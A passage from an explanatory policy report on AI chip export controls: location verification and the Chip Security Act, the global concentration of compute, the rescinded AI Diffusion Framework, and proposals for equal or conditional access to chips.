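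The researchers judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The rest were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. GPS, for instance, is precise to a few metres in good conditions, but its signals are easy to fake and may not reach a chip inside a data centre.

The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare what the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published that October, Feldgoise explains that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. The direction of the result is easy to believe, because inspectors have to travel to every site, while a landmark can test many thousands of chips for little more than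 the cost of testing one.

Simulating many scenarios adds only limited confidence, because the results depend on the assumptions researchers choose, and no government has yet run a ping system on smuggled chips to see how many it catches. A failed ping also gives investigators only a lead, and somebody must then visit the site to find out whether the chip is there. CSET therefore recommends using pings to screen large numbers of chips and inspections to follow up on the suspicious ones.

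CSET and IAPS differ more on how much to expect from location verification. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and says the method's "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. CSET expects verification to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

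Many of CSET's recommendations concern who should run the system. A chip can change hands several times, and a rule that made each owner report its location would depend on the honesty of the people who might divert it. CSET would make one body responsible for knowing where every chip should be and checking that it is there. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. The report also recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the servers, because a company that profits from selling chips has a conflict of interest when it looks for missing ones.

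### Locating a chip and disabling it

Finding a chip and controlling it are separate functions, although opponents and supporters of tracking often argue about them together. Under the system that IAPS describes, a chip's owner states roughly where it is, and the landmarks test that claim. The regulator gains no power over the chip, but if the claim fails the test, the regulator can open an investigation, refuse the buyer further exports or send an inspector.

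IAPS also describes a stronger option, "region locking", in which a chip stops working if it cannot verify that it is in a permitted place. Printer manufacturers already do something similar with ink cartridges. A milder version would slow the chip's connections to other chips until the owner explained the discrepancy, much like the networking cap that Heim and colleagues proposed. IAPS refers readers to *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, for how to engineer such controls. That report discusses "operating licences", digital permissions that a chip would have to renew to keep working.

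Disabling chips would give regulators much more power, but it would also carry greater risks. If a ping system wrongly fails to clear a legitimate chip, an official wastes some time, whereas the same mistake in region locking could cut off computing power that a hospital or bank depends on. The false-alarm rates above are tolerable for choosing whom to inspect, but far too high for switching off chips automatically. Foreign buyers also have reason to worry that another government could disable their chips in a political dispute.

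After Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips, Nvidia said they contained no "kill switches" or encrypted backdoors and argued that both were bad ideas. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that locating a chip by timing a signal requires neither. This is technically correct, but it may not reassure a buyer who suspects that a government able to require location checks today could require a lock later.

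### The Chip Security Act

In the United States the argument centres on the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. It would require exporters to secure advanced AI chips with some mechanism for detecting diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version allows software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, and the options include audits or inventories at the buyer's site, attestations from companies, and pings. Any one of these would satisfy the bill, and the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, would choose which to require.

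The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement, and would have to do so only "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves room for weak checks. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, makes a good practical objection to the phrase "periodic on-site audits". An audit that a smuggler can predict is of little use, so inspectors need to arrive at random or at short notice.

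The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to journalists' questions about his account.

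Nvidia has since made it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates a chip's location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors and that customers can use the results in BIS audits.

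This is the largest deployment so far, but it is small compared with the more than 15 million H100e that Epoch AI counted in January. Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement and did not say what would happen to customers who refused. According to Voltgrid News, the tool relies on signed reports that work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, so it leaves out the H100 and H200. Nvidia would also be checking on its own customers, which CSET's proposal for an independent operator would avoid.

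Supporters of the bill say that it poses no threat to a chip's owner. In *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to critics, the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the text it quotes says only that nobody may read the Act as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Under that wording, the Commerce Department could not use the Act to demand a kill switch, but a manufacturer could still install one, and the government could still seek one under another law.

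By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. In July, lawmakers had moved to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three measures needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet released or voted on the final text of this one.

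Faisal describes the Chip Security Act, part of the package, as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the second option means inventory software, exporters could comply using a method that CSET rejected as insecure. CSET also supports giving companies a choice at first, so they can test different systems, but only among methods that meet its four criteria.

### Whether verification would allow more exports

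IAPS suggests that location verification could also make trade freer, because governments would have less need for export bans or licence requirements that cover whole countries. When officials cannot tell which Malaysian buyers will resell their chips to China, they tend to restrict all of them. If honest buyers could show that their chips had stayed in Malaysia, officials could approve those sales and concentrate on the rest. In 2025, CNAS recommended software for the same purpose, which would let an owner prove that a chip was not in China.

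There is very little evidence that governments would trade market access for verification. The best precedent is an American authorisation for data centres abroad, which BIS made conditional on the applicant's ability to verify that chips had not left the intended country. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, which argues for this trade, notes that BIS explicitly accepted timed signals as one way to verify location. But the authorisation was part of the January 2025 AI diffusion rule, which is no longer in effect. It shows that officials were willing to write such a bargain into a regulation, but not whether exports would have grown or diversion fallen.

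More recent policy has added verification without removing any restrictions. The defence package combines the Chip Security Act with a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China. The ban is consistent with IAPS's argument, which applies best to third countries through which chips might pass. The November 2026 remote-access rule is more relevant because it also covers those countries. Its exemption for American-owned buyers shows that officials will accept ownership as a reason to trust a buyer.

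A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it remotely. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a processor in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A ping would give the same result in both cases. Chinese developers probably get more compute by renting chips abroad than by smuggling them, so a government that wants to limit their compute has good reason to keep its licence requirements even if it can locate every chip.

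Verification could therefore justify relaxing the rules meant to prevent diversion, but not those that restrict who may use a chip. To test the claim about diversion, BIS could exempt verified chips from licensing in one country that the November rule covers, such as Malaysia, then inspect a random sample of sites to see whether the chips were still there.

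## Who has computing power and what wider access would require

A licence exemption for verified chips would help only countries whose companies can afford to buy them, and AI chips have so far gone to very few places. In October 2026 Epoch AI released a database that uses customs records to estimate where they end up. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most chips cross a border on the way to their buyers and appear in these records. An estimated 72% of the compute since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, which leaves roughly 18% for all other countries combined.

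The gap between the US and China is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news site's report on the release, put the American share of new computing power at 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, so the average chip there is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

Electricity data show a similar concentration. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) estimates that the United States had 9.2 of the world's 13.8 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity in 2024, or 67%. The ten largest national markets had 93%. All other countries shared about one gigawatt, slightly less than the New Carlisle site has now.

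### Hosting chips and controlling them

Researchers at Oxford have mapped which countries host AI chips that anyone can rent. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, divides countries into three groups. Those in the Compute North host chips suited to training models, those in the Compute South host only chips suited to running them, and those in the Compute Desert host neither. An Oxford census of nine large cloud companies, reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found AI chips in 132 cloud regions (clusters of data centres) across 33 countries, 24 of which could support training. Brazil was the only South American country on the list and South Africa the only African one.

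The census makes compute look more evenly spread than it is. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains that the method records which types of chip a location offers but not how many. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions, about a fifth, but has nearly three-quarters of the compute. The census also leaves out smaller local providers, private clusters and government supercomputers.

A country that hosts a data centre may have little say over it. American companies run 87 of the AI hubs, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, so at least 61 of those must be outside the United States. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48% of them, weighted by investment. Washington can therefore regulate a good deal of compute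 abroad through the companies that run it, even after the chips have left the country. A local data centre brings the host country jobs and faster connections, but the operator may still have to obey a foreign government.

### Why cheap electricity is not enough

Some developing countries have cheap power and hope to sell computing time abroad. In a World Bank working paper, *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) built a trade model to find out why so few have managed it. In the model, a country's cost of producing compute depends on its electricity, hardware and buildings. Selling abroad adds two more costs. Network delay acts like a shipping charge, and distrust of the host country's government or laws effectively raises the price for foreign customers by a "sovereignty premium".

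After Lokshin calibrated the model for 85 countries and removed the effect of energy subsidies, production costs differed by only 12–20%. Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of a unit of compute and sells at a world price, so even free electricity would save a producer only about a tenth. Modest distrust is enough to cancel that advantage. When Lokshin added the sovereignty premium, developing countries lost nearly all their potential exports to the rich countries of the OECD.

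Borrowing costs also matter more than power prices. If a local company's annual cost of capital is ten percentage points higher than a large American cloud company's, it pays an extra $2,500 a year on $25,000 of equipment, or about $0.29 for every hour it owns the chip. Lokshin's estimate is also $0.29, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. Kyrgyzstan, the cheapest potential producer, has 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity and almost no foreign investment in it. Malaysia, India and Brazil have mid-range costs but attract far more investment.

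The model is about exports, so it applies less to a hospital or university that wants compute for its own use. Such users still face high borrowing costs and often an unreliable grid. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) counts about 256 data centres of all kinds on the continent, compared with 540 in the United Kingdom, and identifies reliable electricity as a major bottleneck. Lokshin's result concerns the price of power, but cheap power is little use if the supply keeps failing. Equal permission to buy chips would remove one obstacle for these countries but not the more expensive ones.

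### Ways to redistribute compute

Sastry and colleagues distinguish two ways of changing which countries have compute. Negative redistribution makes compute harder for chosen countries to get, as with American export controls on China. Positive redistribution ensures that chosen countries get compute, for example to reduce global inequality.

Setting chips aside for poorer countries is probably not the best way to redistribute computing power towards them in most cases, at least for now, because many of them lack the power lines, water supply and specialists that a large data centre needs. Training and finance could change that over time. Several countries could also share one large facility, which would spread the risk and cost but take years to make much difference. The quickest option is to reserve part of existing computing capacity and rent it to users in poorer countries at a subsidised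 price. However, somebody would have to decide who qualifies and stop others from claiming the subsidy, and recipients would need people who can use the compute well. Many economists would prefer to give money and let recipients choose what to buy.

A "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, would be a larger version of the shared facility. Governments would jointly pay for a cluster too expensive for most of them to build alone, and members could use it for frontier models, public-interest research or safety research. Rivals might build trust by increasing their contributions in step. But nobody has agreed how to govern such a body, and Sastry and colleagues warn that in the worst case an oppressive government could gain control of the world's most advanced AI through it.

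Safety and equality can conflict, according to a footnote in the same paper. A government that wants to prevent misuse and diversion would reasonably prefer chips to go to countries with strong state capacity, the ability to make and enforce rules. State capacity tends to rise with wealth, so this preference would disproportionately deny compute to poorer countries and entrench the existing gap. The authors add that some countries in the Global South could already administer such rules, and that helping others to do so would ease the conflict. Training regulators would therefore improve safety as well as provide aid.

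According to another footnote, "open access" to compute may not be a coherent idea, since a chip can't serve everyone at once as open-source software can. According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), manufacturers cannot expand production fast enough to meet demand, and rising costs may price out researchers. If governments removed every restriction, the richest buyers would take most of the supply. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

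### The AI Diffusion Framework

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the most ambitious attempt to decide how much compute each country could have. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy AI chips with few restrictions. About two dozen countries, mainly those under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could buy almost none. All other countries, including Poland, Israel, India and Kenya, were in the middle tier.

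The rule set a default limit for each middle-tier country of 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027 combined. At about 15,800 units per H100, the limit was

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s.

This is about a fourteenth of the compute at New Carlisle. The limit would also have been tight for a country with a single large project. Lokshin mentions a $4 billion development in Armenia with 50,000 processors, which would have used the whole three-year allowance even if each processor were only as powerful as an H100. India, with 1.4 billion people, would have had the same allowance as Iceland, with 400,000, because the limit did not vary by country.

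The limit had several exceptions. Each buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these orders didn't count towards the limit. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double its country's allowance. A company based in a middle-tier country could apply for a trusted status that let it buy about 320,000 H100s over two years, if it met strict security standards. American and allied cloud companies could obtain a broader status that let them build data centres in many countries, provided they kept most of their compute at home or in allied countries and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

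Officials in the Biden administration argued that these rules would keep the most advanced training in places where models would be hard to steal, and would stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through third countries. They also wanted to spread American technology, and thought that published limits and trusted-buyer schemes would be more predictable than deciding every large sale individually. Their strongest argument was that the United States, while it still dominated chip design, could ask buyers for security commitments that they might later refuse.

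Nvidia objected that the rule would restrict ordinary commercial computing and weaken American companies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that countries placed in the second tier would look to China for a more dependable supplier. The European Commission complained that the rule divided its single market, since only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier. Poland and Germany belong to the same military alliance and apply the same EU trade law, so it was hard to explain their different treatment on safety grounds.

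On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Companies never had to comply with the rule, so there is no evidence on whether it would have reduced diversion or pushed buyers towards Huawei. A rapid switch to Huawei would have been unlikely because it had few chips to spare, but governments planning for the 2030s might reasonably have started looking for alternatives.

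The limit would probably have made little difference to most middle-tier countries in those three years. Countries with no AI cloud region were unlikely to buy 50,000 H100s anyway. The limit mattered to India, Malaysia, the Gulf states and a few others with money and plans to build. Elsewhere the harm was mostly political, because the United States had told friendly governments that it trusted them less than their neighbours.

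### Calls for equal access

China has made equal access part of its foreign policy. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system, and opposes using technological monopolies to disrupt the supply chain. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution, with American support, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN's advisory body on AI, then proposed a global fund to which governments and companies could contribute money or computing time for countries that lack them.

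China would gain a great deal from the end of export controls, so it has a stake in the principle it supports, but that doesn't make the principle wrong. A Kenyan or Brazilian official can object to one government deciding how much compute everyone else may have, even if they don't care whether China gets more H200s. The proposed fund also goes further than non-discrimination, since equal permission to buy does little for a country that can't pay.

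By contrast, *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by the American analysts Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), describes AI infrastructure as a source of global power and argues that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. On this view, supplying every country equally would waste an advantage that democracies may not keep for long.

Poorer countries may also have better uses for their money than buying chips. CSET suggests that for a country behind the technological frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than AI sovereignty, or control over the systems it depends on. A health ministry can rent a model through the cloud for a small fraction of the cost of a data centre, without having to replace hardware when better chips appear. Putting adoption first makes sense for a country with an unreliable grid, but it leaves the country dependent on foreign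 suppliers. Chinese developers saw from the American remote-access rule of November 2026 how quickly another government can restrict rented compute.

Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence" as a compromise. A government would identify which parts of its AI supply depend on foreigners, use several suppliers where it can, and insist on technical standards that let it move its work between them. But using three cloud companies gives limited protection if all three are American and must obey the same export rule.

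### Access in return for safety commitments

Cullen O'Keefe, a lead author on the paper by Sastry and colleagues, proposed a bargain in *Chips for Peace* (2024). Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and cooperate to stop non-members from undermining the arrangement. They could share access to models, computing time or chips. The name refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that agreed to use it peacefully.

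Offering governments outside the alliance more compute if they adopt safety rules gives them a reason to do so, which a fixed limit for each country does not. The Diffusion Framework contained a weaker version of this idea, because security agreements could raise a country's allowance. But its conditions were mostly about theft and diversion, and much less about how a buyer tested its models.

The nuclear precedent also shows how such a bargain can fail. In its 1974 nuclear test, India used plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. After delivery, the suppliers could punish India but could not undo the transfer. Chips present the same problem, although they lose value faster than a reactor does.

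If the supplier provided cloud access instead, it could respond to a violation at once. Sastry and colleagues describe a scheme in which customers who want very large amounts of compute must first submit an audit of their model, and lose access if they break the rules. They propose that regulators set those rules, because a cloud company earns more by approving customers than by refusing them. The ability to withdraw access makes the safety commitment easier to enforce, but the offer less attractive to a government that wants independence. A fair agreement would have to limit the reasons for withdrawing access and let the customer appeal, so that the supplier could not cut off a country over a trade dispute and claim it did so for safety.

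### Concentration of power

Critics such as the policy analyst Adam Thierer and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard object to giving any authority this much control over AI. Sastry and colleagues take the danger of such control seriously. Companies could lobby the regulator to block their competitors, and officials could use controls on compute to suppress dissent. Hackers could also take control of mechanisms that disable chips remotely.

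They propose five safeguards. Regulators should leave consumer hardware and small-scale computing alone, and collect as little private information as possible. They should restrict compute in advance only to prevent harms too large to fix afterwards, and review their thresholds at least once a year. The law should also limit what regulators may demand, protect whistle-blowers, and let people challenge regulators' decisions, including in court.

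These safeguards would protect an American company much better than a foreign country. The company can sue, lobby Congress or comment on a draft rule. A university in a middle-tier country could do none of these in practice when the Diffusion Framework set a limit for its country. A system that restricts foreigners needs some way for them to be heard, such as published criteria for refusing a sale and an appeal to a body that the exporting government doesn't control.

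Leaving allocation to the market wouldn't disperse power either, because five companies own most AI compute. The objection that controls concentrate power is strongest against those that let one government decide who gets compute. It is weaker against reporting requirements for the largest users, which would mainly constrain the companies that already have the most power. It can even support subsidies for universities and poorer countries.

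### Equal conditions and unconditional supply

A government can apply many safety controls equally to all countries. It could require anyone who buys more than a certain number of chips, in any country, to register them, accept location verification and report very large training runs. Access would be non-discriminatory because every country would get chips under the same conditions. Supply would still be conditional, since a buyer who hid chips or refused inspection could lose the right to buy more.

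Current policy is far from equal. American proposals for location verification cover exported chips, but most AI compute is in the United States. An equal system would therefore mostly check American data centres, and the US government would have to accept the scrutiny it wants to impose on others. The remote-access rule discriminates more directly. In Brazil, the only South American country on the Oxford list, a Brazilian-owned company needs a licence for AI chips that an American-owned company in the same city can import without one.

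Identical rules can still have unequal effects. A $1 million audit is trivial for Microsoft but could be prohibitive for a start-up in Nairobi. The conditions would therefore need to grow stricter with the size of the cluster, and poorer countries might need help to have a similar chance of meeting them.

Denying chips to whole countries is harder to reconcile with equal access. If American officials fear that smugglers will divert chips or careless developers will release dangerous models, they can write rules about diversion and testing that apply to everyone. But if they fear the Chinese government itself, a Chinese laboratory cannot reassure them by registering its chips, because even honest, well-documented progress would strengthen a rival. Inspectors would also need Beijing's permission to visit.

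A government could deny access only in such cases and apply the same conditions to everyone else. Poland would not need a lower limit than Germany, and Malaysian buyers could earn access through their conduct. This would treat countries more equally than the Diffusion Framework did, but it would not satisfy those who want equal access for all countries. The exporting government would also still decide which countries counted as threats.
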